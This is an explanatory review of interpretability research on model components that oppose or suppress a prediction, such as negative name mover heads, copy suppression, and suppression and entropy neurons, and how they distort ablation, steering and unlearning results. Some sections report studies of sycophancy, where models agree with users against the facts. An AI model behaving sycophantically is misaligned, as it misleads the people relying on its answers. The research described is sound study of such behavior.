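# Components That Oppose a Behavior in Language Models, and How They Mislead Ablation, Steering and Unlearning

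## Background: components, ablation and what it means to oppose a behavior

A language model computes each next word from the combined output of thousands of small parts. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how those parts produce the model's behavior. Researchers in this field look for the parts behind an unwanted behavior, and can then switch off the ones they find. The behavior often weakens, but sometimes it barely changes or gets stronger. One possible reason is that some parts oppose the behavior while others produce it, and a search for parts that affect the behavior can find both kinds.

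*CausalDetox* (2026) reports a small rise in toxicity after switching off attention heads (components explained below) in LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Toxicity rose by 3.1% when the experiment switched off the top 12 heads as ranked by probes, which are simple classifiers that try to detect toxicity from a head's output. When heads were ranked by their estimated causal role instead, toxicity fell steadily, by 6.9% with 6 heads off and by 16.4% with 36. A head that lowers toxicity may carry just as much information about toxicity as a head that raises it, so a probe can rank both highly. The 3.1% rise may have happened because the probe ranking included heads that lower toxicity. It could also reflect general damage, since switching off the top 36 heads in the probe ranking nearly doubled the model's perplexity (its error at predicting text).

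In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the facts, in Gemma-2-9B-it. They extracted directions in the model's activations associated with three styles of sycophancy. Adding the directions for the flattering style to a neutral run reproduced 0.98 of the shift towards that style, compared with only 0.40 for the conflict-avoiding style. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer. Jain and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that the model also holds the signal elsewhere. Redundancy is different from opposition, but either can allow a behavior to persist after an attempt to remove it.

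Removal sometimes works. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) switched off a small set of early attention heads that carry the user's stated opinion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This removed most of the model's agreement with wrong opinions and barely changed its accuracy on plainly worded questions. All of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and neither toxicity nor sycophancy is among the dangerous capabilities that most worry safety researchers, such as knowledge of how to build weapons.

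### How the parts of a model add up

A transformer, the design behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers can only add to the stream, so a later layer has to add the negative of what an earlier one added in order to delete it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons do this, perhaps to free up room in the stream.

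Attention heads, one of the two kinds of component in a layer, move information between tokens. A head gives each earlier token a weight, mixes the information stored at those tokens according to the weights, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the residual stream at the current token. One set of the head's parameters determines where the information comes from, and another determines what the head does with it. Two heads can therefore draw on the same name in a sentence, with one making that name more likely as the next word and the other making it less likely.

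The second kind of component is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which consists of neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) write its output as a sum, m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, with one term for each neuron. The vector v is fixed after training, while the activation m is a number that depends on the input. When m is negative, a neuron whose vector points towards toxic words lowers toxicity. Whether a neuron raises or lowers toxicity therefore depends on the input as well as the weights.

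After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

### A running example: Mary and John

Much of the research on opposing components uses one harmless task, indirect object identification (IOI). The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs this task. The task can be done by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

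An experiment on a behavior needs a readout, which is a number that measures the behavior. For IOI, the usual readout is logit(Mary) minus logit(John). In GPT-2 small, this difference averaged 3.56 over more than 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

This readout splits neatly into contributions. Write o₁, o₂ and so on for the vectors that the parts of the model add to the stream at the last token (the original token vector counts as one of them), and d for the difference between the unembedding directions of "Mary" and "John". Then:

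logit(Mary) − logit(John) = (o₁·d + o₂·d + o₃·d + …) / σ

Each product oᵢ·d is positive if that part favors "Mary" over "John" and negative if it favors "John". The divisor σ comes from the final normalisation, which rescales the stream by its overall size just before the unembedding. (GPT-2's version also subtracts an average and adds a fixed offset, but the contributions still add up.) McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that the logits are a plain sum of the layers' outputs only while σ stays fixed. Removing a large contribution changes σ, which changes the size of all the others but cannot flip their signs, because σ is always positive.

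In an invented example, head A contributes +3, head B contributes +1.5 and a late MLP layer C contributes −1, for a total of 3.5. A and B are supporting components, and C is an opposing component. A component is any part that an experimenter can intervene on separately: a head, a neuron, a whole layer, or a learned feature (a direction in the activations that represents a concept). GPT-2 small contains opposing components for IOI, including two attention heads that Wang and colleagues named negative name mover heads.

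The two labels hold only for a particular model, task and readout. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found that a group of heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model, opposed the right answer when the model had to infer a labelling rule from examples, but supported it when the task was to supply antonyms.

Other readouts can rank components differently. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, mostly trust the logit difference, because a component can easily add a fixed amount to it. The effect on probability depends on the starting point, so adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. However, the logit difference rises equally whether the logit for "Mary" increases or the logit for "John" decreases by the same amount. Looking at the two logits separately distinguishes these cases.

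### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something less informative and measuring how the readout changes. The simplest version, zero ablation, replaces the output with zeros, so head A in the example would add nothing to the stream. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the head's usual output as a kind of constant.

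Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. A head that normally passes on "Mary" then still passes on that a name is due, but not which one. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different prompt, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". A single replacement prompt can give a misleading result, and McGrath and colleagues used 15 for each measurement. The three methods can give different numbers for the same head, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

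Resample ablation is a case of activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter inserts one component's activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and measures how much more likely "Paris" becomes relative to "Rome". Patching from an altered prompt into the original tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behavior, and patching the other way tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. For example, the sycophancy directions in Gemma-2-9B-it were close to sufficient for the flattering style but far from necessary.

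Removing a supporting component should lower the readout, and removing an opposing one should raise it. On one of the rule tasks in Pythia-410M, Wang (2026) found that zero-ablating eight supporting heads lowered the readout by 0.25, while ablating six opposing heads raised it by 0.29. Ablating all fourteen together left it almost unchanged. Someone who ran only the joint ablation might have concluded that none of these heads were involved in the task.

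*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) describes a similar pattern for an unwanted behavior, hallucination, in five models. Ablating the heads that drive hallucination made it rarer, and ablating the heads that resist it made it more common. Ablating equal numbers of both gave rates in between. Ablating random heads made little difference, which suggests that the effects depended on which heads were ablated and not only on the amount of damage.

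### Direct and total effects

In a real model, an ablation rarely changes only one term of the sum. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated technical note, explains that the sum is exact for any single run, but altering one term also changes the later terms nonlinearly, because later layers compute their outputs from the altered stream.

McGrath and colleagues therefore separate two quantities. The direct effect of changing a component is the change in the readout when every other component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change once the later components have recomputed their outputs. In the earlier example, head A contributes +3, and we again hold σ fixed. Removing A lowers the readout from 3.5 to 0.5, a direct effect of −3. If layer C contributed its −1 only in response to A, it now contributes nothing, so the readout settles at 1.5 and the total effect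 is −2.

Zero, mean and resample ablation ordinarily measure total effects. To measure direct effects, researchers either read the component's contribution off the sum of component outputs or use path patching, which inserts the changed activation only along the direct route from the component to the output. Direct and total effects can differ greatly. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the main heads that copy "Mary" to the output of GPT-2 small, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the role (a form of self-repair). A component can also have a positive direct effect and a negative total effect, so a claim that it opposes a behavior should specify which effect was measured.

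### Suppression, opposition and anti-correlation

A component that lowers a token's logit does not necessarily oppose the behavior under study. For IOI, Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. In the running example the repeated name is "John", so the component adds 1 to the readout and supports the right answer.

Chen and colleagues found what looks like the same arrangement in sycophancy, with worse consequences. In one of their tests, the model answers a factual question correctly, and the user then objects ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?") without proposing another answer. Restoring certain heads to their state before the objection moved the model back towards its first answer, and probes could read that correct answer from several of these heads after the objection. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress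 the correct answer and so support sycophancy. The patching result is good evidence that the heads help cause the model to change its answer. The evidence for suppression is more indirect, because a probe shows only that a head carries information about the answer, and the readout was again a difference between two logits. When the user named a specific wrong answer instead, these heads had the opposite effect and worked slightly against the sycophantic reply.

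Two components can be anti-correlated even when neither opposes the behavior. Suppose head A contributes +3 and head B +1 on half of the prompts, and the amounts are reversed on the other half. The heads are perfectly anti-correlated, yet both support the right answer on every prompt, and removing either would lower the readout if nothing compensated. A component that contributes −1 on every prompt opposes the answer but correlates with nothing.

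Even when one component's negative contribution grows along with another's positive one, both may be responding to the same words in the prompt. Determining whether one component reacts to the other requires an intervention. In a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues noticed that late MLP layers had strongly negative contributions where attention layers had strongly positive ones. When they ablated an attention layer, the negative contributions of the later MLPs shrank, which is evidence that those MLPs react to what attention adds to the residual stream.

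### Steering and unlearning

Ablation is mainly a research tool. Steering changes a model's behavior while it runs by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations or removing one from them. Yang and colleagues subtracted a toxicity direction from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which lowered the toxicity score of its text from 0.496 to 0.335 but also made the text less fluent. A vector added at an earlier layer passes through all the later components, including any that oppose the change.

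Unlearning aims for a more lasting change, using further training or editing to remove specific knowledge or a capability from the model itself. A model that no longer produces the knowledge may have lost it, or may have acquired components that suppress it. Yang and colleagues found a related ambiguity in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training a model to prefer some texts over others. DPO made four models less toxic but hardly changed the vectors that their neurons add to the stream. Setting the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their post-training activations reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement. The rest came from small shifts in activation across the MLP layers, where slightly more than half of the neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it closer.

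## Recognising attention heads that suppress a prediction

Wang and colleagues found the two negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, while searching GPT-2 small for the heads that output "Mary". Head 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero. They applied path patching to each head in turn, replacing its output with the output it gave on a sentence about three unrelated names. Replacing the output of heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". These are the name mover heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. Replacing the output of 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased the logit difference, so both heads had been lowering it.

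Negative name movers look much like name movers, except that their output has the opposite sign. Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. The head's copy score is how often that name was among the five highest logits. Name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues then reversed the sign of the output of the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, and ran the same test. These heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

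Wang and colleagues also measured the logit difference with only the 26 heads of their IOI circuit intact. It was 3.13 without head 11.10, 3.27 without head 10.7, and 4.07 without either. Removing the second head therefore raised the logit difference by 0.80 or 0.94, depending on which was removed first.

Wang and colleagues speculated, without testing the idea, that training produces heads that work against the right answer because these heads help the model to hedge. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raising that probability from 98% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.01, but letting it fall from 2% to 1% raises the loss by 0.69. A head that tempers confident predictions could therefore lower the average loss by reducing the loss when those predictions are wrong.

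The two negative name movers were also active outside the IOI task. On a sequence of random tokens repeated twice, most models can predict the second half by copying from the first. Induction heads do this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the logit of the token that followed it. The negative name movers lowered the logit of that same token. Olsson and colleagues had already described heads that do this in their 2022 study of induction heads, and later work calls them anti-induction heads.

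### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, proposed a single explanation for both observations, based on a close study of head 10.7. They use the term "negative head" for any attention head that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens, and argue that the main job of 10.7 is copy suppression. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and war", at the point where the model has read "and":

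1. Earlier layers predict "love" as the next word, because it has just appeared in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to "love", because the residual stream now contains a prediction of that word.
3. The head writes the opposite of the "love" direction to the residual stream, which lowers the logit of "love" and so leaves more probability for "war".

To see how often this happens, McDougall and colleagues took OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its total benefit to the model. In 80% of the sampled cases, the same context word was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head, the two words the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. For example, in "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the head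 lowers the logit for a third "Adobe" right after the second.

The weights of the head give further evidence, and reading them requires no prompts. A head's two sets of parameters are its query-key (QK) matrix, for where it attends, and its output-value (OV) matrix, for what it writes. For the OV test, McDougall and colleagues calculated

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

Here W_E holds the vector of every token in the vocabulary, MLP₀ is the model's first MLP layer, W_OV is the head's OV matrix and W_U is the unembedding. The result is a square table in which each column lists how the head changes every logit when it attends to one token. The diagonal entry is the change to that token's own logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. The exceptions were mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "their".

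The result was similar on real text. When head 10.7 placed more than a tenth of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. The most suppressed token was often closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The head therefore seems to suppress a small family of related words, so a search for exact repeats would miss some of the suppression.

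The QK test checks whether predicting a token draws the head's attention to that token. McDougall and colleagues used each token's unembedding vector to represent a prediction of it, and calculated how strongly the head would then attend to every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the predicted token itself attracted the most attention. A head that attends to earlier copies of the current token might produce the same pattern, because GPT-2 small uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to turn its final vector into logits. When they put the current token in place of the predicted one to check this, the matching token ranked much lower, so head 10.7 does respond to predictions.

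The QK test is more idealised than the OV test, since a real residual stream contains far more than one prediction. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of *Copy Suppression*, examined real prompts on which head 10.7 was most useful. When they restricted the head's input from the attended tokens to the idealised vectors, its attention to those tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The head's attention therefore also depends on something besides a token's identity and how strongly it is predicted.

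### What the 76.9% figure measures

These tests show that head 10.7 can suppress copies, but not how much of its behavior is copy suppression. To estimate this, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and within that output they kept only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit.

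They then compared this stripped-down head with no head at all, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of predictions is from another. A divergence of 0 means that the predictions are identical. The share of the effect explained is

1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

Averaged over OpenWebText, the stripped-down head accounted for 76.9% of the full head's direct effect. It left the model's predictions 23.1% as far from normal as removing that effect did. On the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most, the share accounted for rose to 88.1%.

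The figure covers only the direct path from the head to the output. This path provides most of the head's benefit: ablating it raised the average loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03, while ablating the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. The choice of measure matters more. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% if increases and decreases in loss cannot cancel out. The method also produces high scores fairly easily, since many other late heads in GPT-2 small score above 50%, although none scores as high as head 10.7.

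In a stricter test in the preprint, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention using only the predictions of the tokens in the context, and recovered just 25% of its effect. This rose to 61% when they allowed for related words and fitted two correction factors for each token. In most of the worst failures the head was attending to a capitalised word, which suggests that the test misses some suppression of names. There is good evidence that copy suppression is the main role of 10.7, but 76.9% is not a precise measurement of it, and the theory does not predict when or how strongly the head will act.

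### Harmful on one task, useful on ordinary text

The mechanism explains why head 10.7 opposes the right answer in IOI. The name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers it. This hurts in IOI because the copied word is correct, but the same operation helps in "All's fair in love and war", where the copied word is wrong. The mechanism also explains the head's behavior on repeated random tokens, where induction heads supply the prediction that it suppresses. Across several families of models, McDougall and colleagues found that the heads that most strongly suppressed the correct name in IOI also tended to be the strongest anti-induction heads.

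Removing 10.7 makes the model slightly worse on ordinary text, although the IOI results alone might suggest that the head is a defect and that removing it would help. On ordinary text, the head hurts almost as many individual predictions as it helps, and its benefit appears only in the average. Other heads also hurt many predictions. Most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small directly harm more than a quarter of them. A negative effect on a handful of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a head specialises in suppression.

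The hedging idea has some support. McDougall and colleagues compared the model's predicted probabilities with how often it was right, and found that the model was overconfident overall and that head 10.7's own marginal effect was to reduce overconfidence. However, they also report that the model became underconfident overall when they removed the head's direct effect, which is puzzling if the head restrains confidence.

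 The paper does not reconcile the two results, so the evidence for hedging is mixed.

McDougall and colleagues also suggest that negative heads may form to correct crude copying by earlier layers. A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again, so early heads may learn to copy such words too freely, and later heads may learn to reduce this copying. McDougall and colleagues proposed testing this by examining copies of a model saved at different points in training to see whether suppression develops alongside copying.

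### Suppression that develops late in training

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed the IOI task through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. A model that has learned nothing should prefer "Mary" to "John" half of the time. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy fell to 31.7% at training step 2,000 before recovering to near 100%. The loss on ordinary text, the usual measure of progress, did not reveal this dip, because it kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine other training runs of the same size had the same dip. The dip concerns only the choice between the two names, since at its lowest point the model's top prediction was neither name on almost 99% of prompts.

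Copying heads were already reducing the logit difference at this low point. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of 21 selected heads with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated, which raised the logit difference by 0.804. They then changed the name that these heads read at the first mention of "John", without changing the prompt. The logit of "John" fell by about 2 and the logit of the substituted name rose by about 2.3, which is good evidence that the heads copy whichever name they read.

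The suppressing head developed later. When accuracy was at its lowest, head 8.9 placed only 0.0088 of its attention on the second "John" and had almost no direct effect on that name's logit. A thousand steps later, as accuracy began to recover, it placed 0.849 of its attention there. In the fully trained model, it places 0.934 there and strongly lowers the name's logit.

To test whether this change could explain the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's fully trained parameters into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, which is 35.3% of the total improvement by the end of training. The same transplant recovered 67.9% of the improvement in the 410-million-parameter model and 40.5% in the 1-billion-parameter model. The transplanted head used the early model's own activations, which therefore already contained much of the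 information it needed.

Head 8.9 supports the correct answer, "Mary". Measurements of its output show that it does so by lowering "John", the wrong name, whereas head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the correct name. Replacing head 8.9 in the trained model reduced the logit difference by 2.66. Its support for the answer is expected, because Dahiya and Blondin chose the head whose replacement did the most damage.

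The order of events fits the theory that suppression develops to correct crude copying, but does not prove it, because Dahiya and Blondin did not alter the copying during training to see whether suppression changed. The attention and output of head 8.9 also do not show that an earlier prediction of "John" triggers the head, as copy suppression requires. Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in larger Pythia models, two GPT-2 training runs and the open model OLMo-1B, but established the detailed account only for the three smaller Pythia models.

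### Other and larger models

GPT-2 medium also has a suppressing head that helps with IOI. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that head 19.1 attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers the model's prediction of that name. By the paper's measure, this head contributes more to the correct answer than any other. The same model may also have opposing heads. When McDougall and colleagues ran their QK test on it, the two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly opposed the correct name.

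Merullo and colleagues also tried a task in which the model reads about three colored objects and must name the color of one. Head 19.1 was nearly idle in this task, placing most of its attention on the prompt's first token. The model always named one of the three colors but was right only 49.6% of the time. When the researchers forced the head to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 78.1%. The head was evidently able to help, but nothing in the model was directing its attention to the wrong colors.

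In larger models, the division between heads that promote a word and heads that suppress it is less clear. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but each head had a much smaller effect than in GPT-2 small. On IOI, these models had no separate groups of positive and negative heads. This may be because a model with more heads spreads the same work among them. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found a similar overlap in models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct when they list several answers to a question, such as cities in a country. Attention in the later layers suppressed the answers already given, but most heads both promoted and suppressed tokens to some degree.

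Suppression also helps models handle the word "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), researchers selected five heads in Gemma 3-12B-IT and restored their outputs to what they had been without the negation. This undid 21.4% of the shift between the original answer and the alternative, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. For one of these heads, restoring only what it drew from the answer tokens multiplied the original answer's probability by about 1.14 (a log-probability increase of 0.129). These heads help the model respond to the negation, so they too support the behavior by suppressing a word. Suppression is probably the smaller part of the process, since *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that attention in the middle layers suppresses words related to the negated answer in just over 30% of examples and more often promotes an alternative.

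None of these experiments involved dangerous knowledge, and the models had at most about 13 billion parameters. Copy suppression acts on words that are already in the context. A model that recalls a hazardous procedure from its training has to produce many words that are not in the prompt, and copy suppression would probably not make those words less likely the first time they come up.

### Signs of a suppressing head

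No single measurement identifies these heads reliably. The following signs are more convincing in combination:

- When the head attends to a token, it lowers that token's logit. The OV test checks this from the weights, and on real prompts a plot of attention against the token's logit contribution should slope downwards. Both candidate answers need their own plot, because a head that lowers the wrong answer supports the behavior.
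- The head responds to predictions made earlier in the model. After Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, the effect of head 10.7 on the IOI readout changed from negative to positive. This reaction is one form of self-repair, and copy suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured on this task.
- On ordinary text, the head makes the model's predictions less concentrated on a few tokens. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7, 11.10 and 8.10 stand out in this way, while most other heads have the opposite effect.
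- Ablating the head raises the average loss on ordinary text, even if it improves the score on the task under study.

A head with most of its attention on the first token may be inactive only on the prompts being tested. Head 19.1, for example, would have looked irrelevant in a test that used only the colored objects task.

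## Recognising neurons and layers that lower a prediction

Neurons can also suppress a prediction, and their effects are easier to read from the weights than those of attention heads. What a head writes depends on the tokens it attends to, whereas a neuron always adds the same vector, w_out, multiplied by its activation. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding gives

W_U · w_out

which is a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary. The number shows how far one unit of activation raises or lowers that token's logit, before the final normalisation. The list describes only the direct effect, so it is most reliable for neurons in the last layers, where few later components can react.

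As with the toxicity neurons, the sign of the activation matters. In GPT-2, activations never fall below about −0.17, so a strongly active neuron always pushes in the direction its weights indicate. In many newer models, including Llama, activations can be strongly negative, which reverses the direction of the push.

### Prediction neurons and suppression neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) classifies neurons by how they change each token's score. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and leaves most others almost unchanged. One in GPT-2 medium raises the scores of tokens for whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which usually stand for years. A suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few tokens, such as those containing an opening parenthesis.

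Two standard statistics, calculated from a neuron's effects on all the tokens in the vocabulary, can identify these neurons automatically. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest, and skew shows whether those values lie mostly above or below the average. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. Partition neurons raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower another, so their effects have high variance. For example, one partition neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers tokens that do not.

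Gurnee and colleagues also tested which neurons reappear when a model is retrained from different random starting weights. They compared five such copies of GPT-2 medium on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other copies and averaged the four correlations. Because some neurons will match fairly well by chance among so many candidates, they then subtracted the correlation they got after replacing the other copies' neurons with random mixtures of neurons.

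Of the 98,304 neurons, 1,253 (about 1.3%) had a correlation more than 0.5 above this baseline. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) and higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%). The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, but most neurons are specific to one training run under any reasonable threshold. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

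The arrangement by depth varied less between copies than the individual neurons did. In all five copies, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the model onwards, and then suppression neurons abruptly became much more common in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Those models use separate matrices for input tokens and logits, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both.

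Suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years tends to be active just before a year. Someone who looked only at its activations would probably label it a year neuron, and might amplify it to get more years. Its weights show that the direct effect would be to make years less likely.

### Late layers that lower the most likely token

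Whole layers can behave similarly. McGrath and colleagues saw late MLP layers counteract attention in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model, and called this effect erasure. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's most likely next token, relative to the average logit.

Ablating an attention layer that promotes the token weakens the erasure. After ablations in the middle of the model, the weaker erasure and extra output from other attention layers (the Hydra effect) together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When attention layer 23 was ablated, however, almost all of the response came from the MLP layers, and the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response across prompts.

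The experiment shows that these layers react to a prediction, but not what the reaction is for. The layers may be clearing information the model no longer needs or reducing its confidence. McGrath and colleagues followed only the most likely token, and they leave open whether the layers recalibrate predictions across a wider range of tokens.

A layer's position alone does not show that it is a suppressor. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* studied models listing several answers to a question and found that attention and MLPs in the final layers both raised the answers' logits, especially for answers the model had not yet given.

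### Entropy neurons

Some neurons reduce the model's confidence without lowering any particular token. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, neuron 23.945 (layer 23, neuron 945). The values in its W_U · w_out list varied less than those of any other neuron, which means it adds nearly the same amount to every logit and has almost no direct effect on the probabilities. Yet its weights were the 15th largest of any neuron in the model. This was puzzling because training penalised large weights, which normally shrinks those that don't help.

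They named it an entropy neuron, because raising its activation increased the entropy of the predictions, which is a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how neurons of this kind produce their effect in GPT-2 small:

1. The unembedding turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but it almost ignores about 12 of the 768 possible directions. These directions form what Stolfo and colleagues call its effective null space.
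2. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these directions. This makes the vector in the residual stream longer, but leaves its product with the unembedding almost unchanged.
3. LayerNorm, the final normalisation, divides the vector by σ, which grows with the vector's length.
4. All the differences between logits therefore shrink by the same proportion, and the softmax function gives a flatter set of probabilities.

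In the IOI task, for example, an entropy neuron that raised σ by a quarter would reduce GPT-2 small's average logit difference from 3.56 to 2.85, making "Mary" about 17 times as probable as "John" instead of 35 times. These neurons need large weights because small outputs barely change σ. If a neuron writes at right angles to everything already in the stream, an output one tenth as long as the existing vector raises σ by only 0.5%. Raising σ by a quarter takes an output three quarters as long as that vector.

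An entropy neuron opposes whichever answer is ahead by moving the readout toward zero. It lowers the readout when the model favors "Mary", but raises it when the model wrongly favors "John" and the difference is negative. The same neuron can therefore count as an opposing component on one prompt and a supporting component on another.

### The ablation that reveals the mechanism

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues ablated six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons from GPT-2 small, one at a time, on 25,600 tokens of web text. They used mean ablation and measured the change in the loss in two ways. The total effect was the average absolute change when LayerNorm recalculated σ. The direct effect was the change when they held σ at its original value. The share of the effect that works through LayerNorm is then

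1 − (direct effect) / (total effect)

The total and direct effects hardly differed for the random neurons. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, in some cases many times the direct effect. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B, so the mechanism is common but its share of the effect varies by model.

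An experiment with altered models supports the same conclusion. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, gradually replaced σ with a constant throughout GPT-2 while continuing to train it. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the version with a constant σ. In a control model given only the further training, ablating them still had an effect, though a smaller one than in the original.

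### What entropy neurons do on real text

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, 11.2378, slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but prevents much larger losses on confident wrong ones. In one passage, the model incorrectly assigned a high probability to "Mes" continuing as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

The neuron is also active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy of itself. When they capped the neuron at its average activation from the first half, the entropy of the predictions in the second half fell by up to 70%. On natural text with short repeated phrases, the entropy fell by at most 20%. Switching off the strongest induction head cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4, so the neuron responds to the copying mechanism. Like head 10.7,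 the neuron lowers the model's confidence when it is copying, but without singling out the copied token.

Entropy neurons occasionally change the model's answer. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement followed by a prompt to repeat it, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Some answers matched neither the false statement nor what the model had learned in training. In Phi-1.5, ablating 12 entropy neurons changed 2.5% of these answers to the one in the prompt, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. The ablation changed only 0.4% of the answers that came from the model's own knowledge this way, compared with 0.2% for random sets.

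Tighidet and colleagues highlight shifts towards the prompt of up to 6.2%, with the largest in Llama-3-8B. Rescaling cannot explain a change of answer in this model, because dividing all the logits by the same number does not change their order. The ablated neurons must therefore also have had some direct effect on particular tokens.

The usual search for entropy neurons requires large weights, so it would miss the neurons in Llama-3-8B that write mostly into the null space, which have smaller weights than other neurons. Tighidet and colleagues instead selected neurons by their low variance across the logits and by the share of their output that lies in the null space. However, a neuron with small weights is less able to change σ, so each candidate still needs the ablation test.

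### Pairs that push confidence in opposite directions

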